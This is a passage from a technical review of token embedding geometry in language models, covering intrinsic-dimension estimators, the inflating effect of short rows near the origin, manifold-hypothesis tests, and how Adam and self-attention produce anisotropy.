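| 16,000 | 28 | 49 | 127 | 161 |
| 64,000 | – | 20 | 58 | 60 |
| Full table | 14 | 15 | 39 | 40 |

For Pythia-160M, the estimated dimension of the full table of 50,304 rows is less than a tenth of the estimate for a random sample of 1,000. This is probably because a small sample leaves out most of the tokens closely related to any given one. The row for "cat" may lie near the rows for "cats" and "Cat", but each of those has only a 2% chance of being in the sample. The nearest rows in the sample then mostly belong to unrelated tokens at similar distances.

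Comparing Pythia's table with a random one makes the change easier to interpret. For Gaussian rows with 768 columns, a rough calculation gives a TwoNN dimension of about 140 for 1,000 rows and 180 for 50,000. Both are far below 768 because TwoNN underestimates high dimensions when there are this few points. At 1,000 rows, Pythia's table is hard to distinguish from random numbers. On the full table, its estimate is less than a tenth of the random baseline, which is much clearer evidence of learned structure.

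The estimate does not always fall steadily. K3's estimate rose from 47 to 172 before it started to fall. GLM-4.7's ranged from 16 to 4,470 across the five samples of 1,000 rows, so the median at that size is unreliable. Both models had lower estimates for the full table than for any sample of 4,000 rows or more.

PCA gave the opposite result in Hadfield's samples from BERT, where the dimension rose steeply as the samples grew. Adding rows from the same model reveals more directions in which the whole cloud varies, but it also gives points closer neighbours, which can reveal that small regions vary in only a few directions.

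Sampling tokens at random differs from training with a smaller vocabulary. A random thousand of Pythia's tokens are mostly rare ones, while a model with only a thousand tokens would have common word pieces, each heavily trained. That model's nearest-neighbour dimension might well be lower than 161. Across separately trained models, V predicts the estimate poorly. Gemma 4, with 262,144 rows, has a TwoNN dimension of 10, whereas Qwen 3.8-27B, with 248,320 rows, has 294.

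### Anisotropy from a finite vocabulary

A finite set of random vectors is never perfectly isotropic, even when they are drawn from an isotropic distribution. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (Bocchi, Negri and colleagues, 2026) studies how this anisotropy affects learning, using a model simple enough to analyse mathematically for any vocabulary size and embedding dimension.

The model predicts one token from a sequence of N tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by a d by d matrix specific to its position, adds the products and divides by √(Nd). The prediction is the vocabulary token whose vector has the largest dot product with the result. One copy of the model, called the teacher, has fixed random matrices and labels the training examples. Training adjusts the matrices of another copy, the student, to reproduce these labels.

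Bocchi and colleagues first let the vectors lie anywhere on a sphere. Each label then gives the exact direction of the teacher's output, which supplies d − 1 equations. The student has Nd² numbers to learn, so recovering the teacher takes about Nd²/(d − 1) examples. With d = 512 dimensions, that is about 513 examples for each of the N positions in the sequence.

With a finite vocabulary, a label shows only that the teacher's output had a larger dot product with the correct token's vector than with any other token's. Many different outputs meet this condition, and they form a region around the correct token. Adding tokens divides the space into smaller regions, so each label narrows down the teacher's output further.

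Bocchi and colleagues also find that the best possible student first learns the directions in which the vocabulary vectors vary most, even though the teacher has no preferred direction. Their calculation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and an additional approximation for the vocabulary case.

This unevenness shrinks as the vocabulary grows. In a random table with 512 columns, the largest eigenvalue is about 36 times the smallest for 1,000 tokens, but only about 1.9 times for 20,000. Even before training, embeddings for the small music vocabularies could therefore vary much more in some directions than in others, while those for ordinary text vocabularies should be only slightly uneven.

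The token vectors in the theory stay fixed while the student learns, so it can't predict how the dimension of a trained table grows with vocabulary size V. The theory also treats all tokens as equally common. Real token frequencies are very uneven, and weighting tokens by frequency lowers a random table's participation ratio far more than the finite number of tokens does.

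## Why do nearest-neighbour estimates of the same table disagree?

Nearest-neighbour estimates of the same embedding table disagree mainly because a small group of rows lies unusually close to the origin. These rows are the closest neighbours of most other tokens, all at almost the same distance, and nearly equal distances produce a high dimension estimate. The estimated dimension of Pythia-12B's table is 122 with these rows and 17 without them.

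### From distances to a dimension

The two most common estimators use the rate at which the number of points inside a ball increases with its radius. Doubling the radius of a disk multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball in m dimensions multiplies its volume by 2^m. If the points near a token are evenly spread, the number within distance r of it grows in proportion to r^m, so the distances to its neighbours depend on m.

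TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, needs only the two closest neighbours. Suppose the second-closest is at distance r₂. The closest neighbour must then lie inside a ball of that radius, and every position in the ball is equally likely. The chance that it lies within r₂/x of the centre is the smaller ball's share of the volume, (1/x)^m. This gives

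P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x^(−m).

The density of the points cancels out, so it doesn't matter whether a token lies in a crowded or a sparse region, as long as the density is constant out to the second neighbour. The logarithm of r₂/r₁ averages 1/m, which gives the earlier formula, N / Σ log(r₂/r₁).

Facco and colleagues fit a line to the sorted ratios instead of averaging their logarithms, and they discard the largest 10%. Discarding these ratios raised the estimate from 6 to 22 for 2,500 points from a very uneven 20-dimensional distribution, but left it at 2.01 for a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions.

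Levina and Bickel had already applied similar reasoning to any number of neighbours in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*. Let T_j be the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour. If the k-th neighbour is at T_k, the k − 1 closer ones are spread evenly through the ball of that radius, and each log(T_k/T_j) averages 1/m. The estimate for one token is therefore

m = (k − 1) / Σ log(T_k/T_j), over j from 1 to k − 1.

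Suppose a token's five nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.80, 0.90, 0.94, 0.97 and 1.00. The logarithms of the fifth distance divided by each of the other four are about 0.223, 0.105, 0.062 and 0.030. They add up to 0.421, so the five-neighbour estimate of the dimension is 4/0.421, or 9.5. The estimate from the closest two neighbours alone is 1/log(0.90/0.80), or 8.5. For another token, with neighbours at 0.980, 0.985, 0.990, 0.995 and 1.000, the five-neighbour estimate is 79.

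The estimate for the whole table depends on how these values are combined. Levina and Bickel take the ordinary average, which is 44 for the two tokens. MacKay and Ghahramani later showed that the harmonic mean, here 17, is better, especially for small k, according to *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025). The harmonic mean averages the inverse dimensions, so a few tokens with huge values have little effect. With five neighbours, the ordinary average would be about a third too high even if the points were spread perfectly evenly.

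### Why high dimensions come out too low

Kataiwa and colleagues applied the five-neighbour estimate with a harmonic mean to 100,000 random points from a 300-dimensional Gaussian and got 130 instead of 300. The method assumes constant density around each point, but in 300 dimensions even the nearest neighbours are too far away for that assumption to hold. A typical point is about 24.5 units from the average other point and about 21 units from its nearest neighbour. A ball with a radius of 21 units reaches across much of the cloud. As it grows, most of its new volume lies farther from the cloud's centre, where points are rarer, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than the volume and the estimate comes out too low.

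More data reduces this bias very little, because the number of points needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Levina and Bickel write that all dimension estimators share the bias, and they doubt that calibration on simulated data can remove it, since its size depends on how the points are distributed. *Geometry-Aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (2019) proposes a correction for this bias and for uneven sampling, but the studies of embedding tables discussed here use the uncorrected estimators.

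Quemy measured the bias by placing point clouds of known dimension in a 768-dimensional space. True dimensions of 5, 15, 40 and 80 gave estimates of 5, 14, 28 and 45. An estimate of around 10 can therefore be fairly accurate, but a higher estimate is probably below the true dimension unless something else inflates it.

### Estimates that grow with the model

Kataiwa and colleagues first estimated the dimension of older word embeddings, which give each word a single 300-dimensional vector. The estimates were about 25 for Word2Vec and GloVe and 13 for fastText, which builds a word's vector from shorter strings of letters. All three are far below the random baseline of 130. The difference seems to come from how the methods learn vectors rather than how they split text. When Kataiwa and colleagues trained new vectors on news articles with three tokenizers, Word2Vec's estimates ranged only from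 25 to 27 and fastText's from 11 to 12.

They then measured the embedding tables of nine Pythia models. The estimate fell from 35 for the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, to 25 for the model with 410 million. It was 34 at 2.8 billion parameters, then rose to 78 at 6.9 billion and 122 at 12 billion. The tables widened from 128 columns to 5,120, so the estimates remained a small share of the width.

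Kataiwa and colleagues call the remaining share of the width the "redundancy", and find it is about 98% for most of the models. That overstates how much of the width is unused, because the estimator's downward bias inflates the redundancy. By the same formula, the random 300-dimensional cloud would be 57% redundant, even though it varies equally in every direction.

### Testing the manifold hypothesis

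Giving a whole table a single dimension makes sense only if its parts have similar dimensions. The manifold hypothesis is that data lie on or near a smooth surface with the same dimension everywhere. A finite set of points can't disprove this by itself because, as Binnie and colleagues point out, some curve always passes through all of them. A test therefore has to limit how sharply the surface may bend.

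Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, count the tokens within each radius of a given token and plot the count against the radius on logarithmic scales. The slope estimates the local dimension. It should stay constant at small radii on a gently curved manifold, so they reject the manifold hypothesis for any token where the slope changes significantly.

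They also test a looser model, called a fiber bundle, in which the slope may decrease as the radius grows. A narrow strip of paper behaves this way because it is two-dimensional up close and nearly one-dimensional from a distance. If the slope increases, they reject this model too.

| Model | Median dimension at small radius (middle half of tokens) | Median at large radius | Tokens that fail the manifold test |
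|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 389 (20 to 531) | 14 | 68 of 50,257 |
| Llemma-7B | 4,096 (4,096 to 4,096) | 11 | 33 of 32,016 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 (9 to 220) | 6 | 40 of 32,016 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 108 (2 to 235) | 5 | 54 of 50,254 |

Robinson and colleagues conclude that none of the four tables is a manifold, because the local dimension varies so much and some tokens fail the test. Far fewer tokens contradict the fiber-bundle model: 19 in GPT-2, three in Mistral, one in Llemma and none in Pythia. Robinson and colleagues also argue that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable responses. They base this argument on a theorem about typical transformers and leave experiments on actual responses to future work.

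### A group of short rows

Quemy found that rows close to the origin caused the large values in both studies. Suppose most rows of a table have length 1. Two such rows with a cosine of c are √(2 − 2c) apart, which is about 1.41 if the tokens are unrelated. A row close to the origin is only about 1 away from all of them. It is therefore closer to a given row of length 1 than any other such row is, unless the cosine between those two rows is above 0.5.

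A few hundred short rows near the origin can thus be the nearest neighbours of almost the whole vocabulary. Quemy calls such a group a hub. In high dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so the hub's members are also at nearly the same distance from any given token. With 300 short rows of length 0.1 pointing in random directions in 768 dimensions, a typical token's second-nearest short row would be only about 0.12% farther away than its nearest. From these distances, TwoNN would estimate a dimension of roughly 800, more than the table's 768 columns.

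Real tokens often have a few related tokens nearby as well, which may explain why the two estimators disagree. In the earlier example, suppose the related token at distance 0.80 stays but short rows at 0.880, 0.881, 0.882 and 0.883 replace the other four neighbours. The five-neighbour estimate rises from 9.5 to 38, while the two-neighbour estimate rises only from 8.5 to 10.5. For Pythia-12B's full table, the five-neighbour estimate is 122 and the TwoNN estimate is 46. Without the shortest tenth of the rows, the estimates fall to 17 and 14.

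Quemy reproduced Kataiwa and colleagues' results for six Pythia models, using the same five-neighbour method. He then removed the shortest tenth of the rows, both as tokens and as neighbours, and repeated the calculation. In a separate test, he kept every row but scaled each one to length 1.

| Pythia model | All rows | Without the shortest tenth | All rows scaled to equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
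| 160M | 27 | 10 | 11 |
| 410M | 25 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 1.4B | 32 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 2.8B | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| 6.9B | 78 | 15 | 15 |
| 12B | 122 | 17 | 17 |

Quemy concludes that the corrected dimension doesn't grow with model size. That is true up to 2.8 billion parameters, but the two largest models still have dimensions 50% to 70% higher than the others under both corrections. The growth that Kataiwa and colleagues found was mostly, but perhaps not entirely, an artefact.

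The largest estimates came from the models with the shortest rows relative to the median. In the four smaller models, the shortest 1% of rows were at most about 85% as long as the median row. That figure fell to 79% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 46% in the 12-billion-parameter model. The number of rows shorter than half the median rose from about 280 to 634.

### Checking that the short rows are responsible

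Removing any tenth of a table's rows makes it sparser, which could change the estimate by itself. Quemy therefore also removed a random tenth and, separately, the longest tenth. Neither caused a large drop in the eight tables where removing the short rows had lowered the five-neighbour estimate most. Removing random rows raised the estimate by 6% to 10%, and removing the longest rows changed it by between −4% and +39%.

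When Quemy returned a random quarter of the removed rows to Pythia-160M's table, the estimate rose from 10 to 26, close to the original inflated value of 27. Removing only the shortest 1% of rows had lowered it to 11.

Even a few dozen short rows can inflate the estimate. Pythia-160M's table has 27 padding rows beyond the end of the tokenizer's vocabulary. When Quemy removed the shortest tenth of rows except for these 27, the estimate was still 26. When he removed only the padding rows, the estimate stayed at 27 because the other short rows remained. The five-neighbour method uses only a token's five nearest neighbours, so a handful of short rows nearby can have nearly the same effect as thousands. Deleting only the tokens known to be unused may therefore leave the estimate just as inflated.

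Scaling the rows to equal length keeps the short rows in the table but moves them away from the centre, so they are no longer close to everything else. Scaling the rows and removing the short ones give nearly the same estimates for all six Pythia models, which suggests that the inflation came from row length rather than another property of the removed tokens. Many of the short rows had changed substantially during training, so they are not simply untrained.

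Neither correction gives a single true dimension, because the short rows are part of the table and their distances are correct. However, the short rows break the estimators' assumption that points are evenly spread around each token. Comparing directions also makes practical sense because Pythia, like most current models, rescales each vector before the first attention layer uses it, which removes much of the difference in length.

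### Current models and the exceptions

The same problem affects several large models released in the past year, but its size varies widely. The table shows five-neighbour estimates.

| Model | All rows | Without the shortest tenth | Without a random tenth | All rows scaled to equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 63 | 20 | 67 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 14 | 27 | 13 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 754 | 74 | 804 | 34 |
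| GLM-4.7 | 71 | 18 | 77 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5-0.5B | 20 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| GPT-2 | 15 | 13 | 15 | 12 |

The estimate barely changes for Gemma 4 because all its rows have the same length by design. It also changes little for GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5-0.5B, where no row is shorter than half the median length. These three models tie their input and output tables, while the other models Quemy tested keep them separate. He suggests that tying prevents very short rows because every row then gets an update at every step. The results fit this explanation but don't test it strongly, because only three of the models are tied and one of those has a fixed row length.

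Qwen 3.8-27B has by far the highest estimate. The shortest tenth of its rows contained the nearest neighbour of 99.7% of the remaining rows. The estimate was 223 after Quemy removed the shortest 1% of rows, 74 after 10% and 62 after 20%, all well above the 34 obtained by scaling the rows to equal length. Quemy doesn't explain why. Removing rows may leave enough variation in length for the shortest remaining rows to become the nearest neighbours of many others, whereas scaling removes all the variation.

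Scaling makes the problem worse in GLM-4.7, whose table has 485 rows with lengths close to zero. According to Quemy, these rows share one direction, so scaling turns them into nearly identical points of length 1. They then fill all five neighbour positions for the tokens closest to them, again at nearly equal distances. Quemy writes that this lowers the estimate, but the paper's results show a rise from 71 to 90. Removing the shortest tenth of rows before scaling brings the estimate down to 17.

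Quemy recommends reporting the estimate with and without the shortest tenth of rows, or with all rows scaled to equal length. All three estimates are useful. For GLM-4.7, for example, the scaled estimate alone would have suggested that the table was unusually high-dimensional.

### Which of Robinson's findings survive

The very high local dimensions in GPT-2 disappear when the short rows are removed. Quemy ran Robinson and colleagues' program on 4,000 of the model's tokens. At small radii, the median dimension fell from 507 to 41 after he removed the shortest tenth of the table's rows, and the share of tokens with a dimension above 300 fell from 82% to zero. At large radii, where short rows make up a smaller part of the neighbourhood, the median rose slightly, from 46 to 57.

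In a separate calculation with 20 neighbours per token, the removed short rows had a median dimension of only 14, and the highest dimensions belonged mostly to the longest rows. The dimension was above 300 for 54% of the longest quarter of rows, compared with 4% of the shortest quarter. This fits the geometry, because long rows are particularly far from each other and so more likely to have short rows as their nearest neighbours.

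GPT-2's overall estimate had hardly been affected because it is a harmonic mean. Many individual tokens had dimensions in the hundreds, but each contributed very little to the average of the inverses. The regions of a table also look much more alike without the short rows. Quemy divided each table into regions of up to 800 rows, and in every model the median regional estimate was within about 10% of the estimate for the whole table.

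Some formal rejections remain after the removal: two of the 4,000 tokens failed Robinson and colleagues' test, compared with three before it. But at their significance threshold of 0.001, about four of 4,000 tokens, or 50 of GPT-2's whole vocabulary, would fail by chance. They say their p-values account for multiple testing. If the correction covers every token in the vocabulary, chance can't explain the 68 failures they found, but if it covers only the several tests on each token, most of the 68 could be false alarms. The clearest case, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, would be hard to attribute to chance either way.

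At least for GPT-2, the case against a manifold now depends on a few unusual tokens rather than on a wide spread of dimensions. Quemy didn't rerun the test on the other three models, but Llemma's local estimates are probably inflated too. Their quartiles all equal 4,096, the full width of its embedding table, as if the estimates had reached an upper limit.

### Does the early fall in training need rechecking?

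Kataiwa and colleagues also found that intrinsic dimension fell during training in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, sharply at first and then more slowly. They suggest that common tokens quickly form meaningful groups while rare ones remain scattered around the edges.

The overall fall in dimension is almost certainly real. A random table of Pythia-160M's size would have a nearest-neighbour dimension well above 100, while the trained table's is about 10 after either correction. If anything, the original measurements understate the fall, because short rows inflate the final value to 27.

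The timing is less certain. All rows start at nearly the same length, so there is no group of short rows at initialization. Such a group could form as common tokens' rows grow faster than rare tokens' rows, and the group could then shrink as the rare tokens' rows catch up. The estimate would rise and fall with the group's size, even if the arrangement of the other rows hardly changed. Kataiwa and colleagues first measured at step 1,000, by which time much of this may already have happened.

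Remeasuring the public checkpoints from step 0, with rows scaled to equal length, would separate the two effects and test the claim about rare tokens. If rare tokens have shorter rows than other tokens, as is typical in Pythia, they lie near the centre of the table rather than around its edges.

### PCA on each token's neighbours

A different local method gives far higher estimates. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) run PCA on a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and count the components needed to explain 95% of the variance. In GPT-2-medium, whose table has 1,024 columns, the example tokens need between 508 and 635 components.

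Lee and colleagues conclude that the tokens lie on a lower-dimensional manifold, but their baselines offer little support for this. Random points in a Gaussian cloud of the same width have an estimated dimension of 611, and the lowest estimate for a token is only 17% below that. The small sample keeps even this baseline far below 1,024.

The differences between tokens are more informative than the absolute values. The token "56" has a dimension of 508, and its closest neighbours are other numbers. "Police" has a dimension of 577 and neighbours such as "cops" and "NYPD". The fragment "oit" has a dimension of 635, and its neighbours are unrelated word pieces. Lee and colleagues stress that the absolute values depend on the number of neighbours and the variance threshold, but the link between low dimensions and related neighbours held for the other settings they tried. Tokens with relatively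 low dimensions in one GPT-2 or Llama 3 model also tended to have relatively low dimensions in other sizes of the same family, but this was not true of Gemma 2.

### How 15 and several hundred can both be right

Estimating intrinsic dimension from five nearest neighbours gives 15 for GPT-2's embedding table, while PCA on neighbourhoods in GPT-2 Medium's table gives more than 500. Curvature can cause a gap like this. For example, a closed curve can span 768 dimensions even though a single number is enough to locate any point on it.

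A table made of many separate groups can also produce the gap. Suppose 50,000 tokens form 1,000 tight groups of 50, and each group spreads over ten directions of its own. A token's five nearest neighbours all belong to its group, so the nearest-neighbour estimate is about 10. Its 1,200 nearest neighbours come from 24 groups. Together these can span 263 directions, with 24 × 10 from within the groups and 23 from the differences between their centres. PCA on the whole table could find variance in every available direction.

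The methods therefore measure the table at different distances. Five neighbours are about 0.01% of GPT-2's vocabulary, while 1,200 are 2.4%, enough to include many unrelated tokens. Nearest-neighbour estimates are also biased downward, which widens the gap further. A nearest-neighbour dimension of 15 means that a token's nearest neighbours differ from it in roughly 15 independent directions. A table with 15 columns might still be too small to hold the whole vocabulary, because each group of neighbouring tokens may use a different set of 15 directions.

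## Why do trained embeddings concentrate in some directions?

The rows of an output embedding table come to share a direction largely because Adam takes disproportionately large steps on the rows of rare tokens, and most of those steps point away from the model's hidden states. Hidden states can also share a direction, partly because of how attention works. Both findings mainly explain why the whole cloud of vectors is offset from the origin, which raises the mean cosine similarity but leaves IsoScore unchanged. It is much less clear why variance around the mean is unequal across directions.

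### How one prediction moves every output row

Let h be the last hidden state at one position and e_k the output row of token k. Softmax gives token k the probability p_k = exp(e_k · h) / Σ exp(e_j · h). If c is the correct next token, the loss is

L = −log p_c = −e_c · h + log Σ exp(e_j · h), with the sum over all tokens j.

The first term depends only on the correct token's row and contributes −h to that row's gradient. The second term depends on every row and contributes p_k h to the gradient of row k. Together they give

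∂L/∂e_k = (p_k − y_k) h,

where y_k is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this. The correct row therefore moves towards h, by an amount proportional to 1 − p_c, and every other row moves away from h in proportion to its probability.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is correct. Before scaling by the learning rate, the update moves their embedding rows by +0.5h, −0.3h and −0.2h, where h is the hidden state. In GPT-2, the same update moves one row towards the hidden state and 50,256 rows away from it.

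### Rare tokens and the narrow cone

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, reported that training with tied embedding tables left most rows in a narrow cone, especially when the training set was large. They attributed this to rare and unused tokens, and proposed penalizing the cosine similarity between rows.

Gradient updates could cause this concentration. The rows of unused tokens get nearly the same updates, all directed away from the hidden states. If some direction has a positive dot product with every hidden state, moving such a row the opposite way lowers the loss at every position, however far the row has already moved. A rare token's row is occasionally pulled back toward the hidden states, when that token is correct.

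In *Too Much in Common* (2021), Biś, Podkorytov and Liu found that most of the anisotropy came from a single shift shared by all the rows of the embedding table. Once they subtracted the mean row, the table looked almost perfectly isotropic. They called the mechanism the "common enemy effect", because training pushes nearly every row away from the same hidden state.

Such a shift isn't anisotropy under the covariance definition of isotropy. The near-perfect result after centring is also weak evidence that the rows spread evenly. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) reports that this line of work measured isotropy by mean cosine or the partition score, and centring usually brings the mean cosine close to zero whatever the shape of the cloud.

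### Why Adam moves the mean

The common enemy effect can't move the mean row by itself. In the three-token example, the movements of +0.5h, −0.3h and −0.2h add up to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out that the movements always cancel, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so do the values of y_k. Plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, therefore leaves the mean row of an output table where it started.

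Embeddings can have a mean of zero and still have a high mean cosine. If 90 rows lie at −1 along a line and 10 lie at +9, their mean is zero but their mean cosine is about 0.64. This could happen if many rare tokens drifted one way while a few common ones moved much further the other way.

Adam breaks the balance by scaling each number's update separately. It keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and changes row k by

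−η m_k / (√v_k + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Rare tokens have small squared gradients, so Adam enlarges their steps. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured v during training and found that it was roughly proportional to token frequency, with an average R² of 0.85. A token that is 100 times rarer than another therefore gets a step about 10 times larger for the same gradient.

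If the third token in the example is 100 times rarer than the other two, the movements become +0.5h, −0.3h and −2h. They no longer cancel, so the mean row moves away from h. This argument shows only that the mean can move, but how far it moves depends on how much the steps cancel over the whole of training. That has to be measured by experiment.

### Training with Coupled Adam

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk propose Coupled Adam, an optimiser that replaces each token's v_k with the average over the vocabulary. Every row then gets the same scaling, so the output-side updates sum to zero again.

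They trained pairs of causal models that differed only in this respect. The smaller models followed GPT-2's design and had 125, 355 and 760 million parameters. Each of their settings had three runs. The larger models, with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, had one run each. The table shows six of the 13 settings, with standard Adam first and Coupled Adam second. The offset is the length of the mean row divided by the average row length, and accuracy is averaged over seven language tests.

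| Parameters, training tokens | Offset | Partition score | Test loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 20B | 0.82 → 0.03 | 0.10 → 0.83 | 3.03 → 2.97 | 34.6% → 35.0% |
| 760M, 20B | 0.73 → 0.01 | 0.28 → 0.94 | 2.68 → 2.65 | 38.5% → 39.2% |
| 1.3B, 26B | 0.45 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.96 | 2.433 → 2.448 | 40.2% → 39.6% |
| 1.3B, 105B | 0.43 → 0.09 | 0.40 → 0.82 | 2.278 → 2.277 | 44.6% → 44.7% |
| 2.6B, 52B | 0.40 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.86 | 2.257 → 2.273 | 45.1% → 44.1% |
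| 2.6B, 210B | 0.41 → 0.14 | 0.34 → 0.65 | 2.131 → 2.129 | 49.0% → 49.2% |

Coupled Adam removed most of the offset in every setting, which is strong evidence that Adam's separate scaling causes it. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also trained the embedding tables of the smallest models by gradient descent with momentum, and the mean row stayed within about 0.01 of the origin, as the theory predicts. Those models had a slightly higher loss than the ones trained with Coupled Adam.

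The effect on performance was much smaller. The two larger models did worse with Coupled Adam on the smaller data sets and slightly better with four times as much data. With only one run for each, the differences of 0.001 and 0.002 in loss could easily be noise.

The partition scores contain little information beyond the offset. If a table's rows are spread evenly around their mean μ, the eigenvector version of the score is roughly exp(−‖μ‖). This formula reproduces all 26 scores from the main experiments to within 0.07. For the largest model on 210 billion tokens, standard Adam produced a mean row of length 0.96, for which the formula gives 0.38. The reported score is 0.34. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about whether Coupled Adam spreads the variance more evenly around the mean.

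The partition score can also fall close to zero when the mean row is short relative to the average row length. In one variant of Coupled Adam, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk divided the shared v by 32, which made the steps nearly six times larger. The rows grew to an average length of about 22, and the partition score fell from 0.83 to 0.01. The mean row's length was still only 6% of the average row length, and the loss rose by 0.01.

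Coupled Adam also changed which tokens had long rows. In the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the correlation between a row's length and its token's frequency was −0.66 with standard Adam and 0.77 with Coupled Adam. Quemy found that GPT-2's shortest rows tend to belong to common tokens, which fits the result for standard Adam. Both findings are consistent with a drift that mostly affects rare tokens, since it would lengthen their rows.

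In the same model, the cosine between two words' rows correlated much better with human ratings of their similarity (0.57, up from 0.05). Subtracting the mean row before taking the cosine might achieve some of this gain without retraining.

Some offset remained, and it was largest in the models trained on the most data. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect weight tying, though they did not test this. A tied embedding table also gets gradients from the input side, and those need not sum to zero.

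### Is GPT-OSS really 60 times more anisotropic?

If output gradients cause the offset, the offset should be weaker in untied input tables, which never receive those gradients. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) measured the input tables of six open models.

| Model | Tables, as Shravan lists them | Length of mean row | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | tied | 21.99 | 0.05 |
| SmolLM2-135M | tied | 2.18 | 0.45 |
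| Llama-3.2-1B | tied | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-3-1B | tied | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | untied | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | untied | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The two untied tables have the lowest mean cosines, but this is only weak support, because they also come from much larger models than three of the other four tables do.

Shravan concludes that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has about 60 times more anisotropy than the next model, Llama. This is the ratio of their mean row lengths, 21.99 and 0.35. Shravan excludes SmolLM2 from the comparison because it is the smallest and least trained of the six models. With SmolLM2 included, the ratio is about 10.

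Neither ratio measures anisotropy, because the length of the mean row depends on the scale of the table. Multiplying every number in a table by 100 makes the mean row 100 times longer without changing any angle or the relative sizes of the variances. GPT-OSS ranks only fourth of the six by mean cosine. If the rows within each table have similar lengths, the two columns together imply that GPT-OSS's rows are about 100 long and Llama's about 1, so GPT-OSS's mean row is long because all its rows are long. Shravan did not report IsoScore or any other measure based on the covariance matrix, so we can't tell how evenly these tables use their dimensions.

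Shravan suggests that a large vocabulary, long training, and tied input and output embeddings pulled all of GPT-OSS's embedding rows in a common direction. But the mean cosine between rows is only 0.05, so there is little common direction to explain. The suggestion also depends on the model having tied embeddings, which readers can check in its configuration file.

Shravan attributes SmolLM2's mean cosine of 0.45 to limited training that had not yet separated the tokens. That seems unlikely, since a randomly initialized embedding table starts with a mean cosine of about zero. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's small models, more training data made the offset larger.

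### Self-attention and hidden states

Rare tokens can't be the whole explanation for anisotropy in hidden states. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) found high mean cosines in models that read and predict single characters or bytes, where there are few rare symbols. In three families of speech models, every layer had a mean cosine of at least 0.2. Two of the four image transformers had high values in some layers, while the other two had low values throughout. Image models built on convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels with fixed filters, were mostly isotropic by this measure.

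Godey and colleagues instead point to self-attention, the operation by which each position draws on others. A layer computes a query vector and a key vector from each hidden state. Softmax converts the dot products of one position's query with all the keys into weights, which determine how much each position contributes. Attention is sharp when a few positions get most of the weight.

Godey and colleagues took a single untrained layer with BERT's initial settings, added the same vector to all of its inputs, and varied that vector's length. The outputs always had a slightly higher mean cosine similarity than the inputs. Longer added vectors made attention sharper, but the effect was small with short ones.

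They then followed a BERT-type model through training. In almost all attention heads, the mean query and mean key came to point in similar or opposite directions, while attention grew sharper overall. They argue that this alignment produces large dot products, which allow sharp attention.

There is a gap in this argument. Write a query as its mean q plus a deviation a, and a key as its mean k plus a deviation b. Their dot product is

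(q + a) · (k + b) = q · k + a · k + q · b + a · b.

For a given query, the first two terms are the same for every key, so softmax cancels them. Aligning q with k makes the first term larger but can't sharpen attention. A longer mean query can sharpen attention through the third term, by making all positions favour the same keys. That would explain the result for the untrained layer, where a shared input vector also lengthens the mean query.

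Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they show correlation, not causation, and they don't prove that sharp attention requires anisotropy. Still, their comparison across text, speech and images makes it hard to attribute the anisotropy of hidden states to token frequencies alone.

This account concerns hidden states, but their shared directions could indirectly affect the output table. Output rows move along the hidden states during training, so many rows will also move along any direction that most hidden states share.

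### Learning dynamics and syntax

Bernas and colleagues propose a more general explanation, that training amplifies directions that already carry most of the variation. They assume that vectors near any point lie close to a smooth, curved surface, and argue that grammatical structure favours a nearly flat arrangement with few dimensions.

Suppose a vector on a curved surface lies a small distance t from a given point. It is displaced by about t along the surface's flat approximation at that point, but by only about t² away from it. A layer's weight gradient is proportional to the layer's input, so updates in the curved directions are about t times as large as those in the flat directions. Each update makes the layer more responsive to the flat directions, which may concentrate later gradients there too. The effect should be strongest for common tokens if their vectors stay closest to their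 typical positions.

Bernas and colleagues tested this last condition on embedding tables. They measured how far each token's row moved from its average position across training checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with the logarithm of token frequency, so common tokens' rows moved less. The correlation was much weaker in two bidirectional models.

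The result describes how the rows move over time, not the shape of the embedding table. Rare tokens' rows may move more only because they take longer to learn. Bernas and colleagues also start from earlier findings that common tokens have shorter vectors, but Quemy found the opposite tendency in Pythia-410M, one of the models they tested.

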